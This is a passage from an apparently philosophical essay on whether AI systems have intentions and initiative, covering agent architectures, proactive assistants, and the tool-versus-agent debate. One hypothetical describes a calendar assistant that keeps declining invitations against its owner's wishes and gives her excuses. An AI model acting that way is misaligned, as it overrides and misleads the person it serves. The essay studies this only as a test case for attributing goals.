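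Christian List combines the two approaches in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He requires only that a desire represent a target state or a ranking of such states, and argues that this gives us good reason to regard many AI systems as intentional agents.

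List answers the objection that such talk is only a useful shorthand for a mechanical process. People are also physical systems, and a description of someone's neurons does not make it false that she raised her arm in order to vote. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) replies similarly to the claim that language models "just" predict the next word. It distinguishes deep mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from shallow ones, which depend on it much less, and counts belief and desire as shallow. If intention means Bratman's kind of commitment, it may fall between the two, since it requires something that lasts from the decision to the act, though that need not be made of neurons.

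List also considers the objection that language models give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which suggests that nothing stable produces them. He replies that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so training might produce such beliefs as a by-product, and that whether it has is largely an empirical question. This reply works better for beliefs than for intentions, because an accurate picture of Lisbon helps a system predict the text of a travel guide, while a commitment to go there does not.

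### The debate about language models

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, partly from the Othello experiments, that language models have robust internal representations of the world. These representations share some of the structure of what they represent and result from a process of selection, as some theories of representation require. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether language models have them.

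Coding agents, which write and repair software, are some of the best evidence that machines can have intentions. Such an agent divides a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and tries something else when a test fails. It often writes out a plan and then follows it. Someone who takes the intentional stance would naturally call the plan the agent's intention.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution: the user supplies the agent's goals, a new session starts without memory of the previous one, and the agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of influences, including its training and instructions, with no clear order of priority. The lack of memory looks the least fundamental, since a scaffold can keep notes between sessions. Taking goals from a user does not rule out intention either, because an employee who books flights for her manager intends to book them. However,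 she usually has her own reasons for doing what the manager asks, and it is unclear whether the agent has anything corresponding to them.

They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in the wording of a prompt greatly changes the system's behaviour, it is hard to see the system as pursuing one goal by various means. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate, short-lived agent, so the one playing chess has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Another is that the model has a constant underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its inconsistent statements are evidence of lying. This second reply can turn almost any inconsistency into support for a hidden goal, so it is not worth much unless it predicts which inconsistencies will occur.

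The case is easier to make for a language model inside a suitable program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of memories in ordinary English. The program prompts a language model to rate the memories' importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which it can revise when something happens. The researchers gave one inhabitant the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in her arrangements. Little besides that goal connects these conversations.

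Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider imply that such agents can have beliefs and desires. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience, such as the view that desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case. A sceptic could reply that some of the other theories are too permissive, since several, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, also attribute beliefs to much simpler systems. But besides beliefs and desires, the party planner has a plan that stays in the file and shapes what she does for the rest of the day.

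Other philosophers doubt that language models have any such states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that a model's text inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the originals, as a photocopy does. But they note that models sometimes introduce new names for new things, which is hard to explain on this view. One explanation would be that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

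*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises an objection specifically about intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce text that scores well on a measure of suitability, and it is not clear that choosing high-scoring text involves commitment to any outcome. This is a good reason not to assume that chatbots have intentions, but it does not show that they lack them, because training for high scores could also produce states that work like commitments.

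Iwan Williams has looked for intentions inside language models. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, he listed five features of intentions, drawn from Bratman and others: an intention has the function of bringing something about, can concern the distant future, can be abstract, involves commitment, and has a role in planning. He then examined two kinds of internal state. One represents a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. The other makes particular words more likely, sometimes well before they appear, as when a model writing a couplet settles on a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

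Williams found that both kinds of state can be abstract, guide what the model writes and concern words at least ten places ahead. The evidence for commitment was weaker. After a model has selected "hat" as its rhyme, "cat" may still influence the line, as though the model had not fully ruled it out. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available, so the influence of "cat" need not show a lack of commitment. They conclude that researchers need to observe the system's behaviour in many settings as well as inspect its internal states. In an interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams suggested that the question may have no yes-or-no answer, because a state can have some features of an intention and lack others.

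### Four machines

A thermostat set to 20 degrees fails the behavioural test because its mechanism already explains what it does, which is much the same reason it does not count as perceiving the room. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a common requirement that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The thermostat never pursues two incompatible temperatures, but only because its dial cannot point to two numbers at once.

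A chess engine passes the behavioural test easily. Most people can best predict a strong engine by assuming that it knows the rules, wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett describes a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description fitted how the program played, although nothing in its code stated that rule. An interpretationist can accept the attribution as it stands, while a representationalist has to ask what inside the program plays the role of that thought.

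But a typical engine has no intentions in Bratman's sense. It searches possible continuations, picks the move with the best score, and searches again after the opponent replies. It may reuse earlier calculations to save time, but it will drop the attack it seemed to be preparing if another line scores a hundredth of a pawn higher. A human player who has decided to attack on the king's side will usually continue without re-examining the decision at every move, because she cannot calculate as much. The engine has a goal and an excellent model of its small world, and it plays better than she does even though it makes no such commitments.

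A chatbot that writes a week's itinerary for Portugal has made a plan for the traveller, not for itself. If she stays at home, the chatbot has not failed to do anything it set out to do. It can write an incompatible itinerary for the same week a minute later, and nothing goes wrong. The model may have something more like an intention on a smaller scale, about the text rather than the trip, if its internal states prepare for the end of a sentence while it is still writing the beginning.

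An agent that has to book the trip is a better candidate. Suppose its scaffold adds a task list to every prompt: reserve the flight, book a hotel for the same nights, arrange the airport transfer. When the Friday flight sells out, the agent reserves one on Saturday, moves the hotel booking and leaves the other items alone. The agent reasons from the list about means and rules out a hotel on the wrong nights. One could test whether the entries really play this role with List's criterion, under which a state makes a difference to action if the action would not occur without it and would still occur with it in similar circumstances. For the first condition, one could delete the transfer entry and see whether the agent still arranges a transfer. For the second, one could add a slightly cheaper destination to its search results and see whether it keeps to Portugal.

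An agent that passed such tests in many settings would have intentions in the functional sense, though it might lack whatever conscious experience adds to them. Those intentions would depend on both the list and the model's knowledge of flights and hotels. If the scaffold stopped returning the list to the prompt, the model would still know as much about Portugal, but it might no longer have any intentions to carry out there.

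## What initiative is and how it is built into machines

Computer scientists have treated perceiving and taking the initiative as separate properties of a software agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, gave four properties of agents that a wide range of researchers accepted. An agent runs without people directing each step, and it communicates with other agents. It also perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time (reactivity), and it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness).

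A program that shows an icon whenever mail arrives is reactive. To illustrate pro-activeness, Wooldridge and Jennings imagine an assistant whose owner has sent a paper to a conference. When the acceptance arrives, the assistant looks into travel and soon presents the cheapest and most convenient options. Both programs detect an email, but only the assistant goes on to do something nobody requested.

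Wooldridge and Jennings divide mental states in a similar way. Belief and knowledge are information attitudes, while desire, intention and commitment are pro-attitudes, which guide action. They suggest that an agent needs at least one of each. Definitions like these suggest that people building agents saw initiative as something extra they had to supply, but the definitions can't show that a machine could have information attitudes without pro-attitudes.

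### Three grades of initiative

Initiative has three grades: starting unprompted, choosing one's own means, and setting one's own goals. A night watchman begins his two o'clock round without anyone telling him to that night. A taxi driver waits for a passenger to name a destination, then picks the route. Someone who retires and takes up beekeeping has set her own goal.

A machine or person can have one grade of initiative without another. An alarm clock starts unprompted but can't choose how to do its job, while a taxi driver has plenty of choice but doesn't start until a passenger gets in.

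Castelfranchi distinguished executive from motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). Executive autonomy is roughly the ability to choose one's own means to a goal that may be someone else's. Motivational autonomy involves setting one's own ends. In a later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi called it goal autonomy and described it as the complete form, in which an agent has goals of its own. Such an agent need not be selfish, since it can adopt someone else's goals out of kindness or for pay.

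The lecture also lists the sources of goals. Evolution or a designer can build them in, and an agent can learn them, adopt them from others, or discover them by reasoning. Reasoning is listed only as a source of instrumental goals, because planning finds means. New final goals come from learning, as when a means becomes an end, or through pleasure and pain. If the list is right, a machine that became much better at reasoning would find more instrumental goals but no new final ones, unless something else changed its motives. But the list alone doesn't establish this, and a philosopher who thinks reason can discover what is worth doing would add reason as a source of final goals.

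*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) uses a formal specification language to define goal autonomy more exactly. The framework has three levels. An object is anything with features and possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may belong to somebody else. A coffee cup is therefore an agent while it holds someone's coffee, but only an object when it is unused. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that describes no particular state of affairs but may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

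They also describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. Normally it generates the goal of fitting the next tyre. Without being asked, it may replace that goal with recharging when its battery runs low, and it can generate the goal of pausing if it is about to overheat.

In this framework, an agent need not perceive at all, and the cup doesn't. An object that has sensors but no goal makes no use of what they detect, and Luck and d'Inverno call its perceptual abilities "inert". A robot with power but no goal could move only at random. These points follow from the definitions and are not findings about robots, but they consistently describe a machine that perceives without taking any initiative.

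Engineers gave the factory robot its motivations. If that meant the robot did not set its own ends, the same might be true of people, who did not choose hunger or curiosity. Castelfranchi puts evolution and design under the same heading. A more useful standard is that a system sets its own ends when its goals come from its own standing motives rather than from requests, regardless of who gave it those motives.

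This differs from what many engineers mean by autonomy. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, contrasts generating goals with independence, which is how far a system can get without help. Independence comes in degrees, and people can grant a system more as their trust grows, as an employer does with a new employee. A machine can therefore work alone for days, and be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, without setting any goals of its own.

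### Starting unprompted

A language model does nothing between prompts, so another program has to call it if it is to act without a user's request. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people connect to their messages, files and calendars, describes how this worked in spring 2026. By default, a timer sends the model a fixed text every 30 minutes in place of a user's message. The text tells the model to read a checklist, follow it strictly, not revive old tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. When the model replies with only the code word, the program removes it and sends the owner nothing. An owner who has turned on message delivery sees the assistant stay silent all morning and then send a message by itself, although the model has received a prompt every half hour.

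If the checklist contains only headings and blank lines, the program saves money by not calling the model, so the system takes no initiative. If the checklist file is missing, the program still calls the model, which judges what deserves attention and decides what to do.

Events, such as the end of a long background job, can also wake the assistant. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar timer for another agent, where the user sets both the interval and the prompt. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later version in which these wake-ups are ordinary scheduled jobs. During setup, the program creates one such job, called "Proactive check", and does not recreate it if the owner deletes it.

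A timer does not by itself make the initiative fake, since alarm clocks and empty stomachs prompt people too. Castelfranchi's view of autonomy from the environment provides a more helpful test. In his view, the same stimulus leads an agent to act if its goal is unsatisfied and not to act if the goal is satisfied. By that standard, initiative depends on where the model gets the goal it checks the world against, and in OpenClaw much of that goal comes from the owner's checklist.

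### Choosing the means and the moment

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a system that completes tasks on its own computer, choosing from a set of tools. A user can ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. It then navigates websites, filters the results and asks the user to log in when necessary. It runs inside the kind of scaffold described earlier.

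The user has set only part of the goal here. "Breakfast for four" does not specify whether to buy the expensive fish. A vague request leaves the machine to set some smaller goals itself, so there is no sharp line between choosing how to reach a goal and choosing the goal.

An assistant that can start unprompted also has to choose its moment, since most people would switch off one that interrupted them every half hour. Suppose that p is the probability that the owner wants help now, b is the benefit of a welcome offer and c is the cost of an unwelcome one. Speaking up is worthwhile on average when

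p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

If a welcome offer of help saves five minutes and an unwelcome one wastes one minute, the assistant should speak whenever the probability that the offer is welcome is above 1/6. If the owner is concentrating and an unwelcome offer wastes 20 minutes of her time, that probability has to be above 0.8. Eric Horvitz applied this sort of reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to a program that read email and offered to open the calendar.

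Better understanding improves the assistant's estimate of p, so it will offer help at better moments. The assistant may well predict b and c more accurately too. But the rule also requires it to treat the owner's lost minutes as something to avoid, and being able to predict those minutes does not make it do so.

Developers can instil that weighting by training. Yaxi Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, collected records of people's activity at their computers and had a model suggest tasks it might do for them. Human judges accepted or rejected the suggestions. Lu's team trained a second model to imitate the judges, and built a set of 6,790 events for training assistants to offer help. Their best model scored about 66 per cent on a measure that falls when an assistant offers unwanted help or misses a chance to help. So training could increase a model's tendency to volunteer, and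 in this case people's approval shaped that tendency.

### Setting ends

Some researchers build systems that invent their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. Cédric Colas and co-authors surveyed these systems in 2022 and called them autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Such an agent generates a goal, such as stacking a red block on a blue one, tries to reach it, and uses its own test of success to compute the reward for reinforcement learning. If the block lands on the table instead, the agent can relabel the attempt as a success at putting a block on the table, and learn from it.

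The agent also needs a way to choose among possible goals. A common method is to prefer the goals on which it is improving fastest. If its success rate has stayed at 95 per cent for pushing a block and at 0 for balancing one on its corner, but has risen from 20 to 35 per cent for stacking, it will practise stacking. A researcher chose the rule that favours progress, though nobody chose stacking itself. The rule works like one of Luck and d'Inverno's motivations.

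Language models can do something similar. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model write programming problems and then solve them, and checked its answers by running the code. The model's reward for proposing a problem is the share of its attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. A problem it solves a quarter of the time gets a reward of 0.75, and one it always solves gets 0. Training with this reward pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve.

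These systems show that engineers can build machines that choose their own goals, at least within limits. They don't support the idea that such goals come with understanding, because people wrote each system's goal generator and reward rule. The researchers add self-chosen goals so that the system will learn more, so if anything, the goals lead to understanding. Other researchers have left agents running with no task, which tests whether a model takes up projects when nobody has built a goal generator for it.

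### A clash in the calendar

An AI assistant that checks a calendar every hour can show how these grades combine. At ten o'clock the program runs the model, which reads the calendar and finds that a budget meeting on Thursday overlaps with the owner's dental appointment. It checks when her colleagues are free and suggests moving the meeting to four o'clock.

| Step | Whose decision |
|---|---|
| The program wakes the model at ten | The owner's, or the developers' if she kept the default interval |
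| The model opens the calendar | The owner's, because her checklist includes it |
| The model treats the overlap as worth reporting | The model's, guided by the checklist and its training |
| The model suggests moving the meeting and not the dentist | The model's |
| The meeting moves to four o'clock | The owner's, when she accepts |

The middle row is the hardest to assign. A checklist may include "anything urgent" without defining it, and an overlap between two provisional lunches might not qualify. The model has to supply the standard, using something it has learned about what people find urgent from text and from training on their approval. The owner doesn't see most of that standard unless it produces a message she didn't want.

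So far the assistant has started without a prompt, because of the timer, and chosen some of its means. Suppose it then notices that meetings keep clashing because the owner accepts too many, and it adds "reduce the number of meetings" to its own checklist. Something like this is technically possible in the later version of OpenClaw, where an agent can rewrite its job's private notes during a run. Nobody requested this new goal, but it may still be instrumental, serving the owner's wish for a workable week.

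One could test this by having the owner reply that she likes her meetings. If the assistant deletes the entry, its goal depended on hers. If it keeps declining invitations and gives her excuses, her wishes no longer explain its goal, and the decision to pursue that goal is hard to attribute to anyone but the assistant. Even then, it could be acting this way because its training rewarded tidy calendars.

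### Tool AI and the pressure towards agents

The design claim predicts that people will build initiative into machines because it is useful. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that they do not have to in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, which starts from the example of Google Maps. It scores many routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

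Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then presents the result in a form people can use, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can have the system display the result without acting on it. He thought people should assume by default that very general AI would work as a tool, since practically all existing software could run that way.

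Yudkowsky had already replied in an earlier essay that a powerful system needs goals even to decide what to think about, which is a form of the competence claim. Another objection was that a tool must act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its data as fixed and explain what other data would be useful, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once these had proved reliable. He also considered the worry that rival teams would build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

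But if a tool differs from an agent only in the last instruction of its program, anyone with a good tool can easily turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might recommend this change. Asked for the best plan that its owner's resources allow, it may find that it is the most effective of those resources and propose that the owner let it act. Someone would still have to accept the proposal before the tool could act.

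The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will accept, for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic argument is that a person who has to approve every action becomes the slowest part of the process. If human review takes up a fraction h of the time, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / k).

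If a human accounts for a fraction h of the delay, faster software can't speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/h. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can never go more than twice as fast by improving its software. Gwern also points out that customers mostly want results, such as being at their destination, and that directions are a substitute.

"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, provides a test of whether human review remains worth having. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, the humans' errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess has clear rules and an undisputed winner, so this pattern may not apply to work where people disagree about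 what counts as a good result.

Gwern's technical argument is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. Researchers learn more from the same number of patients if a medical trial can stop early, or shift patients towards treatments whose effects are uncertain, than if it follows a fixed plan. A neural network can also choose which parts of an image to examine and which examples to learn from. The best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent that may decline to act can do whatever a tool does. Gwern acknowledges that this proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

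This argument supports less than the essay's title suggests. A network that selects where to look in an image is selecting a way to do its task, and nothing in the examples requires it to have goals beyond that task. Not all learning depends on action, either. V-JEPA 2 learned most of its model of the physical world from recorded video, with no control over what the video showed.

The products of 2025 and 2026 mostly support Gwern's economic argument. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that executes tasks, and OpenClaw's users leave an agent running all day. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories try to make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Karnofsky's default picture has not held up well as a forecast, but these products still keep his separation of calculating from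 executing in places, for instance when an agent stops for the user to log in.

ChatGPT Pulse does not fit neatly on either side. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) presented it as a way for ChatGPT to start the conversation, because a chatbot that only answers questions can help people only with what they know to ask for. Pulse did research overnight and, as Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported, delivered five to ten cards a day. Like one of Karnofsky's tools, it only displayed its results, but it started work without being asked. The agent that OpenAI had released two months earlier carried out tasks, but only on request.

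In June 2026 OpenAI was replacing Pulse with scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the reason was that proactive features had proved most useful when they were personalised, oriented towards action and steerable by the user. Companies seldom explain such decisions fully, and cost may also have mattered. With scheduled tasks, the user says what the morning briefing should cover, and OpenClaw's move to editable jobs also gives the owner direct control over each check. Both products still start work unprompted, but the user sets the goal. This is close to what Drexler calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence to the tasks and roles that people give it.

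The commercial case for machines that set their own goals is weaker. Someone who pays for an assistant to manage her calendar has little use for one that would rather pursue its own interests. Demand is more likely to come from settings where nobody can specify the goals in time. Norman and Long (1995) argued in *Alarms* that agents in the real world must be able to create goals autonomously, and a robot far from its operators would be an obvious case. Training is another case, because once a model has solved the problems that people have written for it, its developers have a reason to let it write the next ones.

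## Whether understanding alone can move a mind to act

A cook who realises that the oil is about to catch fire will normally turn off the stove. Philosophers have asked for over two thousand years whether such a realisation is enough by itself to make someone act. Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only thought directed at some end does. If he was right, the cook's knowledge of hot oil explains her action only together with something else, such as a wish to save her kitchen. A defender of the conceptual claim, which makes intention part of what "understanding" means, then has to show that nobody can understand without also having some such wish or goal.

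### Hume's argument and Smith's

David Hume gave the best-known argument against this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In outline:

1. Reasoning either compares ideas, as arithmetic does, or discovers causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he has to pay.
3. Discovering causes and effects moves people only if they already care about one of the things involved.
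4. So reasoning alone never moves anybody to act.

The third premise is easiest to see with an effect that nobody cares about. The cook may know that closing a drawer will shift a crumb two millimetres to the left, but knowing this won't lead her to close the drawer or leave it open. Hume thinks that if she were equally indifferent to fires, knowing that heat ignites oil wouldn't move her either.

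Critics of the first premise, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer in Fake Nous' *Moral Motivation*, argue that people also come to know what is good or right, and that this knowledge can move them. Even if Huemer is right, his argument may not help the conceptual claim much, because a world model consists largely of knowledge about causes. A system could forecast the fire without any view about whether fires are bad.

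In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith restated Hume's conclusion in terms of the different directions of fit of beliefs and desires:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world should match.
3. Desires are states of this kind, and beliefs are not.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

Smith explains the metaphor by what beliefs and desires tend to do. If the cook believes the stove is on and then sees that it is off, her belief normally disappears, but if she wants it on, her desire stays and disposes her to switch it on.

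This argument shows that an agent must have a desire, but not where the desire came from. Perhaps the cook acquired it just by coming to believe something. To show that understanding alone cannot produce an intention, Hume's followers must also claim that beliefs cannot produce a new desire without the help of an old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out one argument for this claim, which is that if beliefs could produce desires on their own, people with the same beliefs would have the same motives. Yet two people may both believe that they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, and only one of them writes a cheque to Oxfam. Opponents answer that the two probably differ in some other belief, or that the one who doesn't give has a stronger motive for keeping the money.

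The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau describes a case in which a belief seems to be enough to make someone act. A student convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school. The courses don't interest her, and she drops out after discovering in a summer job that she loves carpentry. He argues that she never wanted to be a lawyer, so her mistaken belief that she did must have led her to enrol. A follower of Hume can reply that she wanted to please her parents, or wanted the pay and prestige. Someone looking for a further desire can nearly always find one, so examples like this are unlikely to refute Hume's theory, but for the same reason they don't support it much.

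Evidence from the brain has not settled the matter either. Timothy Schroeder and colleagues concluded from textbook neuroscience that beliefs and judgements don't seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. But May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that such findings show at most that a desire comes before normal action, which many of Hume's opponents accept. These opponents dispute whether a desire must also come before the judgement that something is worth doing.

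### Understanding that motivates

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires exist only because the person has recognised a reason. Suppose a man who is not hungry now buys a sandwich because he knows he will be hungry on tomorrow's train. On Nagel's account, he wants to buy it because he sees that his future hunger gives him a reason to do so today. A man who could not see this would be treating his future as less real than his present. Nagel argued similarly that other people's needs give us reasons because other people are just as real as we are.

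If this is correct, a machine with no needs of its own might still acquire a motive by understanding that the people in the kitchen are real and that fire would hurt them. Hume's followers would say that the man with the sandwich already cares about his future comfort, and that a machine would have to care about people first. Nagel's argument also assumes that the machine can recognise reasons, which is more than predicting what will happen and how people will feel about it.

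John McDowell went further in two papers of the late 1970s, arguing that a lack of motivation can be a gap in understanding. A kind person who notices that a friend is upset at a party sees the situation in a way that already moves her to go over. According to McDowell, someone who notices the friend's tears and stays with his drink does not see the situation quite as she does, even if he could describe it in the same words.

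McDowell's view supports the conceptual claim most directly, but it relies on a narrower definition of understanding. He could deny that a machine fully understands the friend's distress even though it might predict exactly when she will cry, explain why, and say what would have prevented it.

J. E. J. Altham gave the name "besire" to a state that is both a belief and a desire. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* counts the defenders of besires as one of the two main camps opposed to Hume's theory. An obvious objection is that no state could have both directions of fit, since it would have to both give way and persist when the world doesn't match it. Margaret Little replies that a state can have each direction of fit towards a different proposition. The kind person believes that someone ought to comfort her friend, and desires that someone do so. If the belief is true, she has no reason to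 give it up just because nobody has comforted the friend yet.

Even if besires exist, that would not show that every mind that understands has them. Most beliefs, such as the belief that oil burns, seem to be ordinary beliefs rather than besires, and a system might have only ordinary ones.

### Judging that something is right

Bromwich (2013) observes that people tend to test whether someone really judges an action to be right by whether that person is motivated to do it. If a man says he ought to return a lost wallet but has no motivation to return it, we may doubt that he means it. Motivational internalism is the thesis that this link is necessary, so that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.

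J. L. Mackie found an extreme version of the view that understanding alone can motivate action in Plato. On Mackie's reading, Plato trusted his philosopher-kings with unlimited power because knowledge of the Good would by itself make them pursue it and would overrule any contrary inclination. Mackie thought a property that moved everyone who grasped it in this way would be too strange to exist. Present-day internalists make a much weaker claim, since they accept that other desires can outweigh the moral motive.

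Smith's main argument for internalism is that motivation follows changes of mind. Suppose a friend convinces a woman that the abortion clinic she has been picketing does nothing wrong. We would expect her to stop picketing, without assuming that she also has a separate wish to do whatever is right. Smith thinks that a good person cares directly about things like justice and her family's welfare, and that caring only about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, would be a fetish. Externalists, who deny that moral judgement has to motivate, answer that a good person can care both about doing the right thing and about these particular things.

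If internalism is true, a machine that judged it right to rescue the people in a burning house would have some motivation to rescue them. Its designers could not make it understand value without also motivating it to act on that understanding. A machine with mistaken moral views would likewise be motivated to act on them. But this would apply only to judgements about what ought to happen, and a machine could understand stoves, storms and chess without making any such judgement.

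Some internalists argue that moral judgements always motivate and beliefs alone never do, so moral judgements are not beliefs. On this view, called noncognitivism, judging that cruelty is wrong means having an attitude more like a desire. A machine could then know every fact about a fire and its victims without having made a moral judgement. To make one, it would also need the attitude, so its motive would have to come from something other than its knowledge of the facts. This argument therefore does not support the conceptual claim.

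When Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, he considered the possibility that some moral facts motivate anyone who grasps them. He replied that an agent might be extremely good at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp those facts. Someone can therefore accept internalism and still think that a machine could be highly intelligent, in Bostrom's sense, without being motivated by moral facts.

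Critics of internalism point to the amoralist, a rational person who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them. Internalists usually answer that such a person isn't really making moral judgements. A criminal who tells the court that he knows he did "wrong", hoping for a shorter sentence, may mean only that other people call it wrong. R. M. Hare called this the "inverted commas" use of the word. A chatbot could be using moral words in the same way. It can learn from human writing which acts people condemn, and predict their verdicts on new cases, without condemning anything itself.

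But this answer does not work for everyone. A woman who has worked for the sick and poor for 20 years may decide that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to go on, and means what she always meant by it, but the judgement no longer motivates her. To allow for such cases, some internalists have weakened their thesis so that the motivation can come from connected judgements, such as her own earlier ones or, in a version that Jon Tresan considers, those of her community. If a belief can count as moral because similar beliefs motivate other members of the community, a machine that had learned its morals from people might make real moral judgements without being motivated by them. But it is unclear whether a machine could belong to the community in the relevant way.

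Depression also poses a difficulty for besires. A depressed man may know that he ought to visit his sick brother and have no inclination to go. If his judgement and his former motive were a single besire, it is hard to see how he could lose the motive and keep the judgement. Smith, who rejects besires, says that moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are practically rational, and that depression can interfere with their practical rationality. Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's claim is trivial. It would also tell us little about machines, because we would still need to know whether a machine that understands a great deal would want to do what it judges best.

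Roskies argues that patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, are real counterexamples to internalism. They do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning and make normal moral judgements, but they often fail to act on those judgements. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating, when they see emotionally charged material. Roskies takes this missing response as evidence that their judgements don't motivate them.

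Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have replied that these patients may use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what others think, and also that they may be motivated after all. Either claim would save internalism. It is hard to tell from what the patients say whether they are making a real moral judgement or accurately reporting other people's, and the same problem arises in testing language models.

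### The Weather Watchers

The cases so far involve people, who have many desires even when something fails to move them. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined beings that cannot act at all, which he called the Weather Watchers. In his description, as given in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), they are intelligent and sentient, and they have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires. They conceive of an objective world in space. They live rooted to the ground and are deeply interested in the local weather. They lack the physiology for any behaviour and have no disposition to behave, so nobody else could observe any effect of their mental lives.

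A Weather Watcher might see a dark cloud, expect rain within the hour, hope that it passes to the north, and feel disappointed when the first drops fall. If this description is coherent, a mind can perceive, understand and even want things without acting on its own initiative or being disposed to. That would count strongly against the view that initiative is part of what these words mean.

Strawson stipulated that the Weather Watchers have desires, because he wanted to separate desire from behaviour. The case therefore does not show that a mind could understand without wanting anything.

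Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers also leaves some room for intentions. Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson is concerned with overt, public actions, not things like doing arithmetic in one's head. A Weather Watcher could perhaps decide to count clouds until sunset, and keep at it. So the story counts against the claim that understanding entails intentions to change one's surroundings, but not against the claim that it entails intentions of some kind.

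In *Wanting and Affect*, Neil Roughley describes "Disaffected" Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather, in a mental act that one could express as "let it be sunny", and note whether the weather meets them. Roughley counts this as the core of wanting, though he admits that we might not ordinarily call it wanting. He also holds that a being must be able to believe things to want anything, but could arguably believe things without being able to want.

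The beings would be a real counterexample to the conceptual claim only if they also stopped setting standards and did nothing but perceive and forecast. If Roughley is right that belief may not depend on wanting, this description contains no contradiction. But being able to imagine such beings is weak evidence that they are possible, since someone who thinks that believing requires wanting will say we have imagined something that merely resembles a believer. The forecasting part doesn't have to be imagined, because the predictor in V-JEPA 2 forecasts the result of a movement and has no target of its own. The remaining dispute is over whether such forecasting amounts to understanding.

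### The functionalist objection

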